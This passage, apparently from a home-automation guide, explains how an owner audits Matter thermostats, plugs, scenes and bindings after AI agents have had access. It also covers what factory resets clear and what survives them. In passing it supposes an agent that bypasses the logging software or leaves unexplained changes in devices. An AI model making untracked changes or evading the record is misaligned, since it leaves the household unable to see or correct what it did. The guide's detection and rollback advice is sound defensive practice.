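The attribute also covers only the setpoints for an occupied room, so it doesn't show who changed the unoccupied setpoint, a hold, a limit or the calibration offset. For the occupied setpoint, the best available evidence of who changed it is a match between the thermostat's timestamp and a call in the software's record. An external change with no matching call came from another source, or from an agent that bypassed the software.

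### A periodic check

Records can be incomplete, so it helps to compare them with the devices' current settings, perhaps once a month and whenever an agent's access ends. If the owner saves a full set of readings before connecting the first agent, the software can later identify what has changed. Without those readings, any unusual setting in the house could be left over from an agent.

For a home with Matter devices, the software can go through these items:

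1. **Fabrics.** Read each device's list of fabrics and look for any that nobody recognises.
2. **Holds and schedules.** Read the hold and its expiry time together, and the active schedule. On an ecobee, read the whole stack of events.
3. **Scenes.** List the scenes in each group with GetSceneMembership, then read each one with ViewScene.
4. **Bindings.** Read the binding lists, access lists and group memberships of all devices, because half of a link may be on a device that seems unrelated.
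5. **Defaults.** Read power-on settings, switch-on brightness, fade times, setpoint limits and calibration offsets.
6. **Other places.** Check the hub, the makers' cloud accounts and any message broker.

Scenes are the easiest to miss. GetSceneMembership lists the scenes in one group at a time, and as Silicon Labs explains, each endpoint has its own scene table, so a device with two lamps needs two checks. The device reports how many scenes the fabric has on each endpoint. If the lists for an endpoint add up to six scenes but the device reports seven, one is stored under a group the software hasn't checked.

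A hub can't read another fabric's scenes, because scene commands work only within the sender's own fabric. If the agent has its own fabric, the owner should use the agent's controller to list its scenes before removing that fabric.

A Joint Fabric makes the fourth item easier because it has a central store. According to Matter.js, this store contains the groups, the bindings and access entries that make up their membership, and the administrators' settings. The device-wide defaults still have to come from the devices.

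The software can ignore a setting that matches the starting point or results from an effect the owner has agreed to keep. If a recorded effect should have ended but hasn't, the software can offer to run the undo call. If a setting has changed and no record explains why, it should ask: "The plug in the garage now turns on after a power cut. In September it stayed off. Did someone change this?" It should leave the setting alone until somebody answers, because a resident may have changed it to keep a freezer running.

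### What a factory reset clears and costs

A factory reset creates work of its own. On a Matter device, it empties the lists of fabrics, certificates and access entries, which removes every controller, including the owner's. The household then has to add the device again to each system it used and recreate its scenes and bindings.

A factory reset also replaces the owner's settings with the manufacturer's, when the owner usually wants the settings from before the agent's change. If the freezer's plug was set to turn on after a power cut, the factory setting may leave it off. A thermostat may lose its schedule and an offset that corrected a faulty sensor.

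Some effects survive a device reset because they are stored elsewhere. A wall switch keeps its binding entry for a lamp after someone resets the lamp, and the hub keeps its automations. A message broker can deliver a retained "open" command to a garage door controller as soon as the controller reconnects.

Some resets also leave settings in place. The command-line tool manual page *shelly matter reset* describes a command that removes a Shelly device from all its Matter fabrics but keeps its Wi-Fi, name and other configuration. An auto-off delay that an agent had changed would probably remain, since it is one of Shelly's own settings. Clearing those settings requires a separate full factory reset.

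A full reset is worth the trouble when the device changes hands, or when an untrusted party had Administer access and the records are unreliable. The owner should save the current settings before the reset, then review each one and restore only those that someone in the household can explain.
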